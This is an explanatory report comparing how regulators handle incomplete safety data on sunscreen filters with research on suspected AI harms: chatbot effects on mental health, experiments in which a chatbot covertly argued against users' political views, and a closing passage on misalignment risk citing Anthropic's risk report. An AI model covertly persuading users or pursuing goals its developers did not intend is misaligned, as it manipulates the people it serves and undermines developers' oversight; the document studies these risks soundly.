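Researchers also applied bemotrizinol to the skin of rats for two years, at doses up to the highest practical level, and found no significant increase in tumours with dose. Rats and rabbits given up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day by mouth had no reproductive or developmental effects related to the filter. Because of these results and the low absorption, the FDA did not ask for a second cancer study. It also saw no need to calculate a margin of safety, since the animals had shown no notable harm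 at the highest doses. DSM had submitted two reproductive studies that the agency said were unnecessary.

The FDA gave some weight to the filter's history abroad. It counted sales in Australia and Canada as grounds for accepting the request for review, since they were the only two countries that met the law's conditions for comparable marketing and monitoring. It also cited human experience as a reason not to ask for a full set of general toxicity studies. But it still relied on animal studies to assess the risks of cancer and reproductive harm, as it had proposed to do for the older filters.

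But DSM started with an easier ingredient. Bemotrizinol molecules are nearly three times as heavy as oxybenzone molecules, and larger molecules generally pass through skin less easily. DSM could reasonably hope for low blood levels and a shorter list of tests. A company defending oxybenzone would start with far higher blood levels and rat studies that had already found some signs of harm. Its prospects would be worse even with the same exclusive rights.

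### The 2025 law and the 2026 guidance

Congress tried to break the deadlock in a spending law that took effect on 12 November 2025. Kruger, in *New OTC Drug and Sunscreen Provisions Passed in Congress*, lists several changes to how the FDA must judge sunscreen ingredients:

- The FDA must use standards that allow for real-world evidence, which comes from ordinary use or medical records, to supplement traditional clinical trials.
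- Its final orders on sunscreen ingredients must take account of historical safety data on filters that the United States has already accepted for sale.
- Those orders must also take account of the role of broad-spectrum sunscreens of SPF 15 or higher in preventing skin cancer.
- The agency must report every year on its progress in allowing alternatives to animal tests, and had one year to issue draft guidance on how companies can use them.

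The provisions on historical data and cancer prevention strengthen the manufacturers' position, because the FDA must now consider two of their main arguments before it removes a filter. But the agency can still find the sales record insufficient as evidence about slow-developing harms such as cancer, and medical records rarely show which filters a person used. In Kruger's account, Congress did not tell the FDA to accept any particular substitute for an animal study. The listed provisions also provide no money for the missing research and set no date for a decision on the twelve filters.

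The FDA published the draft guidance in March 2026. Its notice, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), uses the term "new approach methodologies" for methods such as cell tests, organ chips (small devices that hold living human cells) and computer models. A company that wants to use one has to explain which question it will answer, show that it is relevant to human biology, describe its technical performance and show that it is good enough for that purpose. The guidance applies to drugs in general, including non-prescription drugs for the skin. It is not binding and does not endorse specific methods.

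This gives sunscreen makers a clearer idea of what they would have to prove. They would still have to pay for the proof, and a method that one company validated could help its competitors as much as a new animal study would. This also leaves open whether the FDA would accept any combination of methods in place of the two-year cancer study. That summer, PETA (2026) was still asking the agency for guidance on specific non-animal methods for assessing UV filters.

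During the comment period for the bemotrizinol order, some people asked the FDA to evaluate the filters already on the market or to accept alternatives to animal testing. In its *Final Administrative Order (OTC000039)* (2026), the FDA replied that these requests were outside the order's scope and noted that it had not dealt with the 2021 proposal. The removal of PABA and trolamine salicylate in September 2026 did not affect the twelve filters with missing data, and the FDA had set no deadline for supplying that data.

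## How other regulators handle the same gap in evidence

The FDA left the twelve filters on sale at their existing strengths and waited for companies to send data. European and Australian regulators faced many of the same gaps, but they used the studies they had to calculate how much of each filter a product could safely contain. Some laws instead let a regulator order the missing studies by a fixed date. Two of these laws are American, though neither applies to sunscreens sold under the monograph.

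### How to calculate a margin of safety

In the European Union, the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS), a panel of outside scientists, advises the European Commission on whether a filter is safe at a given concentration. The Commission can then change the legal limit. Australia regulates most sunscreens as medicines, but the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) monitors them after they go on sale instead of evaluating them beforehand, according to its *Seeking feedback on improvements to the regulation of sunscreens in Australia* (2026). The products may contain only permitted ingredients. TGA's *Sunscreen ingredients* says that some of these were in use before the Therapeutic Goods Act of 1989 and that officials accepted them because of earlier oversight and a long history of safe use. Australia, like the United States, therefore admitted some old filters partly on their record.

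Both regulators rely on the margin of safety, but they estimate how much people absorb instead of measuring it in the blood:

absorbed dose = sunscreen applied × share absorbed × concentration of the filter

margin of safety = no-harm dose in animals ÷ absorbed dose

They normally want a margin of at least 100. By convention, this allows for people being ten times more sensitive than the animals, and for some people being ten times more sensitive than others.

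TGA's *Safety Review of Seven Active Sunscreen Ingredients* (2025) used these figures for oxybenzone:

- **No-harm dose:** 67.9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, from Nakamura and colleagues' study of rats exposed before and after birth.
- **Sunscreen applied:** 673 milligrams per kilogram a day. This is the agency's highest estimate, for children aged one and two, averaged over a year. For a child of 13 kilograms it comes to about 8.7 grams a day.
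- **Share absorbed:** 9.9 percent. The average in a laboratory test on pig-ear skin was 3.1 percent, and the SCCS had added two standard deviations of 3.4 points each because the data were limited.
- **Concentration:** 10 percent, the most that Australia allows.

673 × 0.099 × 0.10 = 6.66 milligrams per kilogram a day

67.9 ÷ 6.66 = 10.2

The margin is about a tenth of what the TGA wants, so the concentration would have to fall to about 1 percent. At the American maximum of 6 percent, the margin would be 17.

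A margin of 10 means that toddlers' estimated dose of oxybenzone is ten times lower than one that caused no observed harm in rats. This does not show that oxybenzone harms toddlers, but the margin is too small to allow for differences between rats and people and for errors in the data. If the TGA had used the average absorption of 3.1 percent, the margin would have been about 33 and the acceptable concentration just over 3 percent. The conclusion that 10 percent is too high is therefore fairly secure, but the exact limit depends heavily on how cautious the assumptions are.

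For oxybenzone, the TGA accepted a rougher comparison than the FDA wanted. It compared the dose that rats ate with a human dose estimated from tests on pig skin. It also averaged sunscreen use over the year, which makes sense for harms that build up slowly. But for harm to a fetus, a few weeks of heavy use at a vulnerable stage of pregnancy may matter more than the yearly average.

### The European limits

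The SCCS reviewed oxybenzone, homosalate and octocrylene in 2020 and 2021. It did not derive separate no-harm doses for hormonal effects, because the evidence on them was inconclusive. The Commission then set these limits:

| Filter | Limit | End of sales of older formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Oxybenzone | 6% in face, hand and lip products other than sprays; 2.2% in body products | July 2023 |
| Octocrylene | 9% in propellant sprays; 10% in other products | July 2023 |
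| Homosalate | 7.34% in face products other than propellant sprays | June 2025 |

Manufacturers may also use up to 0.5 percent oxybenzone in other cosmetics to protect the product itself from light. Britain has set its own limits on oxybenzone, which take effect in July 2026 (Citeline, *UK Oxybenzone Limits Take Effect July 2026*).

The European limit for oxybenzone on the body is 2.2 percent, more than twice the 1 percent that the TGA calculated, although both rest on the same rat study and the same absorption figure. The difference comes from how much sunscreen each regulator expects people to use. The SCCS normally assumes that a 60-kilogram adult applies 18 grams a day, or 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. At the European limit, the absorbed dose is about 0.65 milligrams per kilogram and the margin of safety is 104. The TGA built its own model because Australians apply sunscreen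 more often and in larger amounts, and it based the calculation on toddlers, who have more skin for their weight.

Homosalate shows how far a limit can move when the data are poor. In June 2021 the SCCS concluded that the filter was not safe at 10 percent, the European maximum at the time, but was safe at up to 0.5 percent. By December it had accepted 7.34 percent in face creams and pump sprays. Face products cover much less skin, so the same no-harm dose allows a much higher concentration.

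That no-harm dose is doubtful. It comes from the unreliable rat study of homosalate, in which even the lowest dose, 60 milligrams per kilogram, affected the males. The SCCS divided 60 by three to estimate a harmless dose, then halved the result to 10 milligrams per kilogram because it did not know how much homosalate the rats had absorbed from the gut. The TGA used the same figure but noted that nobody knows whether the effects in male rats are relevant to people.

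### Australia's review of seven filters

The TGA chose seven filters common in Australian sunscreens. Six are among the FDA's twelve, and the seventh, ethylhexyl triazone, is not on the American list. The table gives the TGA's figures for the highest concentration that Australia permits, with doses in milligrams per kilogram per day.

| Filter | Maximum concentration | No-harm dose | Absorbed dose | Margin of safety |
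|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octinoxate | 10% | 450 | 0.59 | 757 |
| Ethylhexyl triazone | 5% | 1,000 | 3.37 | 297 |
| Ensulizole | 4% | 40 | 0.14 | 286 |
| Octocrylene | 10% | 76.5 | 0.33 | 235 |
| Avobenzone | 5% | 450 | 2.46 | 183 |
| Oxybenzone | 10% | 67.9 | 6.66 | 10 |
| Homosalate | 15% | 10 | 5.35 | 2 |

Laboratories had measured the absorption of octinoxate, ensulizole and octocrylene as an amount per square centimetre of skin. The TGA multiplied that amount by the area of skin covered each day, 336 square centimetres per kilogram of body weight.

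The agency judged the first five filters to be low risk and recommended no change to their limits. For homosalate and oxybenzone it recommended restrictions through the Poisons Standard, the national schedule of controls on medicines and chemicals. It set out several options, depending on who uses the product and where:

| Type of sunscreen | Homosalate | Oxybenzone |
|---|---|---|
| Existing maximum | 15% | 10% |
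| Whole body, all ages | 0.28% | 1% |
| Face, or face and hands, all ages | 0.68% to 1.87% | 2.5% to 6.8% |
| Face, or face and hands, adults only | 2.7% to 11.4% | 9.8% to 10% |

The lower figure in each range is for daily use on the face and hands, and the higher is for use on the face alone on 240 days a year. At 0.28 percent, homosalate would add little protection, so the whole-body option would in practice remove it from ordinary sunscreens. But manufacturers can make strong sunscreens with much less than the present maximum. The TGA noted that Australian products claiming SPF 50+ contained as little as 3 percent homosalate.

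The agency also proposed limiting benzophenone, an impurity that forms as octocrylene breaks down and that may cause cancer. In one study of 16 products containing octocrylene, the average benzophenone content rose by between 14.5 and 199.4 percent during six weeks of accelerated ageing. A regulator that approves a filter may therefore still need to limit the substances that form as it breaks down in storage.

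The public consultation closed on 12 August 2025, according to the TGA's *Proposed amendments to the Poisons Standard* (2025). The TGA planned to publish an interim decision in early 2026 and then consult again, but in July 2026 its web page still listed that decision as forthcoming. Xinhua's *Australia moves to tighten sunscreen rules amid concerns over SPF claims* (2026) reported in October that the agency was working on wider reforms to SPF testing and ingredient quality, and mentioned no new limits for homosalate or oxybenzone. The old limits appear to have stayed in force for more than a year after the review called them too high.

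Manufacturers had argued that they needed a significant period to avoid waste and disruption, according to an industry presentation that the TGA (2026) released under freedom of information law. They also reminded officials that the World Health Organization had just added sunscreen to its list of essential medicines for children.

### What a limit can and cannot settle

Some scientists thought the Australian proposal was too strict. In Healthed's *How safe are the chemicals in sunscreen?*, the pharmacologist Ian Musgrave called the agency very cautious for using a wide safety margin under worst-case conditions. He also pointed out that clinical studies had found no effect on fertility, hormones or fetal development. The TGA itself described the proposal as precautionary and based on animal data.

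The opposite error is also possible, because the TGA's approval of the other five filters rests on incomplete evidence. None of the seven no-harm doses came from a lifetime cancer study. The dose for avobenzone came from a study in which rats ate the filter for 13 weeks. A margin of 183 is good evidence against damage that appears in 13 weeks, but little evidence about tumours that might take years to develop. The agency also calculated each margin for a single filter, although many products contain several, and left out metabolites and exposure from other cosmetics. It said five of the seven filters, including avobenzone and octocrylene, had possible hormonal effects that needed further study.

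The disagreement between the FDA and the TGA over avobenzone is therefore mostly about what to do when a cancer study is missing. The TGA called the filter low risk because the available studies showed an adequate margin of safety. The FDA would not call it GRASE until someone had done the cancer study. In answering questions about its review, the TGA (2026) stressed that Australia makes its own decisions based on local conditions.

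A lower limit reduces exposure straight away, which is an advantage over waiting if the filter turns out to be harmful. The regulator can still ask for more studies. The European Commission, for example, limited the use of homosalate while another EU body was demanding new tests.

### European chemicals law and the Symrise cases

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies that make or import a chemical to register it and supply safety data. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks the registrations and can order missing studies. Symrise, a German company that imports homosalate, was its lead registrant, so it had to respond when ECHA checked the file in November 2016.

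ECHA's final decision, in March 2018, required Symrise to provide four studies of homosalate. Three are animal studies, covering repeated doses, fetal development, and reproduction across generations. The fourth is to identify the substances homosalate breaks down into. The deadline was 20 September 2021, about 42 months later.

Symrise appealed, arguing that EU law bans animal tests for cosmetics and that homosalate has no other use. The appeal suspended the order. ECHA's Board of Appeal rejected the appeal in August 2020 and gave Symrise the full 42 months again, until 25 February 2024. Symrise then sued. Citeline's *Symrise Appealing REACH Animal Testing Mandates To EU High Court* reports that the company also failed to have the tests suspended during the case, despite arguing that they would cause it "irreparable damage".

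The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2023) dismissed Symrise's case against animal tests on homosalate. The judges held that the cosmetics law forbids companies to rely on new animal tests to show that a product is safe for consumers, but does not cover the workers who make it, whom REACH also protects. Symrise replied that consumers, who rub the filter into their skin, are far more exposed than workers in protective clothing, and that the SCCS had already assessed the risk to consumers. But under REACH, Symrise could avoid the tests on grounds of exposure only by documenting that everyone's exposure was negligible at every stage of the chemical's life, and it had not tried to do so.

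The ruling leaves manufacturers in an awkward position. They can't use a favourable animal study to prove that a cosmetic is safe, but ECHA's board acknowledged that an unfavourable one could force the product off the market. Symrise therefore had good reason to resist being made to pay for research that could reduce its sales and do little to protect them.

The new deadline came more than seven years after ECHA first checked the file. The TGA's 2025 review still listed the same four studies as necessary to resolve concerns about homosalate, although its literature search ended eleven months before the studies were due. If a company misses a REACH deadline, ECHA refers the matter to national authorities, which apply penalties under their own laws. Companies that have registered the same chemical share the cost of a required test.

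The EU General Court ruled the same day on a parallel case about octisalate, another of the FDA's twelve filters. The TGA had left octisalate out of its review because an American expert panel on cosmetic ingredients had found it safe as used. ECHA wanted new animal studies of the same chemical, so regulators outside the United States also disagreed about whether the existing evidence was enough.

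### Studies the FDA can order for prescription drugs

The FDA has a power of this kind over prescription medicines under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007. The agency can require a company to study a serious risk after a drug has been approved, whether the risk is known, suggested by early signs or merely possible on the available data. If the drug is already on the market, the FDA needs new safety information before it can impose the requirement. It must also find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring of medical records would not be enough to assess the risk.

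The company holding the approval must propose a timetable, pay for the work and report on its progress. If it breaks the timetable without good cause, it may no longer lawfully ship the drug, and the FDA can seek fines. The 2007 law set these at up to $250,000 for a violation and up to $10 million for continuing violations in a single proceeding. These limits have since been adjusted for inflation.

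Even so, companies have often been slow to complete these studies. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. It is hard for the agency to stop sales over a late study when patients depend on the drug.

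Section 505(o)(3) does not cover non-prescription drugs, so the FDA could not use it to order any company to run a cancer study of avobenzone. It is also clearer who should pay for a study of a prescription drug, because each approval has one holder.

### Pesticide data call-ins

American pesticide law sets out how companies that share an ingredient must provide data on it. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can send every company with a registration for the ingredient a "data call-in", a demand for the studies the agency needs to keep the registration in force. Each company has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to provide the data. It can run the studies, join with others or offer to share the cost. If the companies cannot agree on how to divide the cost, an arbitrator decides. Companies that buy the registered ingredient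 from a supplier to make their own products are generally exempt, since they help fund the studies through the price they pay.

If a company does nothing, or stops partway, the EPA can give notice that it intends to suspend the registration. The suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the company complies or asks for a hearing. The hearing covers only whether the company failed to do what the law required and what should happen to existing stocks, so the EPA does not have to prove that the pesticide is harmful. Once the company supplies the data, the EPA lifts the suspension.

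Under a rule like this, a company that left the Sunscreen Consortium would have had to contribute to the research or give up the ingredient.

Even so, the EPA can let deadlines pass. In 2013 it required more than 20 studies of DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, from its only manufacturer, AMVAC. One of them, a study of the thyroid in adult and developing animals, was due in January 2016. The EPA did not give notice of suspension until April 2022. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study that August, more than six years late, and the EPA suspended the registration in August 2023 because other data were still missing. It lifted the suspension that November, after AMVAC supplied the missing data.

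The thyroid study led the EPA to conclude that DCPA could harm the fetuses of women exposed to it, with possible effects including low birth weight and impaired brain development. In August 2024 the agency stopped all use of the weedkiller by emergency order, its first such order in almost forty years. People had been exposed for years while the study that revealed the danger was overdue. DCPA is an unusually bad case, and it is not evidence about whether any sunscreen filter is harmful. But it shows that a serious risk can go undetected when a study is missing, and that a power to suspend sales works only when the regulator is willing to use it.

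### How the rules compare

| Rules | Sales while data are missing | Deadline | If companies do not act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA sunscreen monograph | Continue at existing strengths | No fixed date | FDA may remove the filter | Companies that volunteer |
| EU cosmetics law | Continue within new limits | Date for ending sales of old formulas | Products that exceed the limit become unlawful | Each company pays to change its products |
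| Australian proposal | Continue; lower limits proposed | Not yet set | Products would become unlawful if limits take effect | Each company would pay to change its products |
| REACH | Continue | Set in each order; about 42 months for homosalate | Penalties under national law | Registrants share the cost |
| Section 505(o)(3) | Continue | Timetable for each study | Fines; shipping the drug becomes unlawful | Holder of the approval |
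| Pesticide data call-in | Continue unless the EPA suspends them | 90 days to respond, then a date for each study | Suspension until the data arrive | Registrants, with arbitration |

None of these systems takes a product off the market just because a regulator has asked for more data. They differ mainly in what happens later, and only the last three identify a company that must produce the evidence.

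When a regulator forces a company to test an ingredient, the company may decide that the ingredient earns too little to justify the expense and drop it, even if the tests would have shown it to be safe. If several sunscreen makers did this, people would have fewer products to choose from, and some might use less sunscreen.

The tests also kill many animals. Symrise estimated that the homosalate order would require about 3,300. PoliticsHome's *European Court decision renders ban on animal testing for cosmetics meaningless* puts the total for homosalate and octisalate at more than 5,500, including rats, rabbits and fish. Symrise had asked to run the studies one after another, because a bad result in an early one might make the largest unnecessary. It estimated that this would take 54 months, a year longer than ECHA allowed. ECHA answered that none of the three animal studies could replace another,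 and the court agreed.

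## AI products in use whose harms are suspected but unconfirmed

Research on AI products, like research on sunscreen filters, varies in how close it comes to measuring harm. Sometimes a company knows only how many people use a product. Sometimes researchers have found a warning sign, such as growing attachment to a chatbot, that may or may not lead to harm. In a few cases, they have tested for the harm itself. The table compares three suspected harms.

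| Suspected harm | What researchers have measured | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots damage some users' mental health | Signs of distress in conversations; attachment, loneliness and well-being over periods of up to a year | Whether chatbots cause psychosis, suicide or lasting isolation |
| Chatbots covertly change users' political views | The change in opinion after eight weeks | Effects on votes, on other topics and over years |
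| Capable models act against their developers' intentions | Incidents during testing; results of safety tests and monitoring | Whether models have harmful tendencies that the tests fail to detect |

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025 the company that makes ChatGPT estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three figures for the people who use the chatbot in a given week:

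- 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania,
- 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent,
- 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two figures come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, an article on the Australian Psychological Society's website. Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the figures together would count them more than once.

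False alarms can greatly inflate estimates of rare events. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users who had no symptoms of psychosis or mania, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, most of the 0.07 percent the company reported. The company accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases. It also warned that its methods are changing and that later figures may not be comparable. The system can't count people who never mention their distress to the chatbot.

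Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users with suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms would not show how ChatGPT affects them. Many people have such thoughts or symptoms without using a chatbot, and OpenAI did not compare its users with anyone else. OpenAI also counts someone who mentions a suicide plan and then calls a crisis line at ChatGPT's suggestion the same as someone whose plan ChatGPT encouraged.

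OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses in such conversations that fell short of the company's guidelines. It gave no rate for real conversations before or after the update, so how many poor responses remained is unknown. In deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader marked 91 percent of the updated model's responses as acceptable, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI did not report what happened to the users afterwards.

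Individual cases are another kind of evidence. The two case reports on trolamine salicylate were convincing because doctors already knew how it affects the blood. With chatbots, one family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Such cases may come with a transcript of exactly what the person read in the days before the crisis. But a transcript cannot show whether the crisis would have happened anyway, and a handful of cases is too few to estimate how common the problem is.

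### The four-week trials

To find out whether chatbots change people's mental health, researchers have to assign people to different kinds of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, run jointly by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how people talked to ChatGPT (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice) and what they discussed (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

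Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial could only compare ways of using it and could not show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, had caused these changes. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used either of the two voices were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text.

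The voice results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Voice users spent 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can distort the comparison, even in a randomised trial.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whom the same 981 people would rather talk to about personal problems. Daily conversations with AI shifted their preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In two further experiments, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI system. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text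 conversation. Participants rated the AI support as better only if they had asked for AI. But talking to AI made them more willing to choose AI in future, even if they had asked for a person. This is a warning sign that chatbots could displace friends, though the studies measured stated preferences, which may differ from how people later spend their time.

The largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a friendlier chatbot is riskier. The researchers made five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a set of numbers called a steering vector to its internal calculations. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotion and expressed interest in a continuing relationship. The researchers randomly assigned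 each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to one topic, either emotional matters or politics, and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

One study varied a model's warmth the way a dose-response study varies the dose of a drug. Participants who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more of them intended to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth of 0.5, on a scale from -1 to 1, and fell at the highest level. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28.

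The warmer versions had no detectable effect on health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. That is good evidence against a large average effect over four weeks. People who talked about emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who talked about politics. But they were no worse off than people in a second trial who had used the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so that comparison is less certain.

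Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that occurs in addiction. About 23 percent of participants showed it. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop the pattern. The estimate was one more in every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one. Epidemiologists call these figures the "number needed to harm", but the harm here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, and nobody had diagnosed these people with a dependency.

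None of these trials included a group that did not use a chatbot. A smaller trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), included one. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion showed no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. If the participants were split evenly, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

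All of these trials are also far too small to detect rare crises. At the rates OpenAI reported, a group of 981 people would include fewer than one person a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and one or two with signs of suicidal planning. If a chatbot doubled a risk of 0.07 percent, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Researchers could therefore find no average harm in a trial of a thousand people even if ChatGPT seriously harmed a small fraction of its 800 million users.

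### Heavy use and loneliness

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove that effect.

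*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, surveyed 1,182 American adults who had already chosen to use Character.AI, a companion chatbot service where people talk to fictional characters, simulated partners and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. People with heavier use at follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

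The researchers argue that chatbots take up time that people would otherwise have spent with friends and family. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person. An increase of one standard deviation in that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through lost company:

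0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being

This is very small. It also depends on the order of events, which the study cannot establish because the researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, when they also measured chatbot use and well-being. People who feel low may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot instead. Intensive use at the start did not predict lower well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end.

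Another problem is that almost 63 percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. People with higher well-being and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but they could not correct for reasons for dropping out that they had not measured. They had also recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so the study excluded anyone who tried it and quickly gave up.

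The existing research therefore cannot show whether heavy use causes distress or results from it, and both could be true. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest how a cycle could begin, with one conversation making the next more likely. A more direct test would be to ask a random half of a group of heavy users to cut back for several months, then compare the two halves.

The evidence also has a gap on teenagers. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but their own participants were all 18 or over, and Kirk and colleagues also studied adults.

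### Evidence that chatbots help

Several experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least temporarily. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), researchers had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Participants were less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a comparison group. The researchers analysed only those who completed all seven days, so people who disliked the chatbot and quit would not have reduced the measured benefit.

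*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a longer randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, at several institutions. Participants given the app had to use it at least twice a week for a semester, and they used it on 3.5 days a week on average. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those who had the app. The researchers included everyone assigned to the app in their analysis, however little they used it, which makes the result more convincing. They suspected that the app worked partly because it encouraged people to do things with others, such as expressing gratitude. If so, the trial provides little evidence about companion chatbots designed to keep people talking to them.

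The timing of measurements explains some of the disagreement between studies. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month, and the warm chatbots did not improve people's health. Researchers can therefore find a benefit if they measure loneliness five minutes after a chat but none if they measure it a month later.

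Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day looks unlikely to have a large effect, good or bad, on most adults' mental health within a month. The evidence is much thinner for heavy users, teenagers and people who are already ill, the groups that most worry clinicians and families. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Kirk and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, both much older than the models people use now.

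### Covert political persuasion

Researchers had good reason to worry that chatbots could change people's political views. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. Much of their advantage came from how quickly they could supply information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and human-length messages.

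AI persuasion can have lasting effects and change what people do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

In experiments on chatbot persuasion, researchers assign people to a conversation meant to persuade them, but most people open a chatbot to write an email or plan a meal. Making the laboratory conversations more persuasive could not show whether a company or government could quietly influence people during these everyday tasks.

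Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

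Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which is enough to rule out a covert effect close to the size of the open one, but not enough to measure the small covert effect precisely.

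The two results resemble the sunscreen dispute over full-label and ordinary use. The open conversation, like the FDA's maximal usage trial, tests a high dose, and it measures what AI persuasion can do under those conditions. The covert chatbot is closer to ordinary use, in which the topic may rarely arise. Sunscreen labels tell people to use the high dose, but chatbot users are under no instruction to argue at length about economic policy, and they can leave if the chatbot tries to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

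In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong results from experiments have not carried over to the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the same technology. This apparent lack of real-world effects is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because covert persuasion is designed to go unnoticed.

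The experiment suggests that one version of the harm is small, but it covered only one kind of policy and one chatbot over eight weeks. A chatbot that steered conversations towards politics, or gave false information about a candidate, might have a larger effect. An average shift of 1 point could also matter in a close election if it carried over to votes and a widely used chatbot pushed everyone the same way. Open persuasion also remains a concern where campaigns can get people to take part in a conversation. Still, researchers tested a plausible fear with a proper comparison group and got a usable answer in eight weeks. Nobody has run an equivalent test for a cancer risk from avobenzone, and doing so would take far longer.

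### METR's review of misalignment risk

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models, covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

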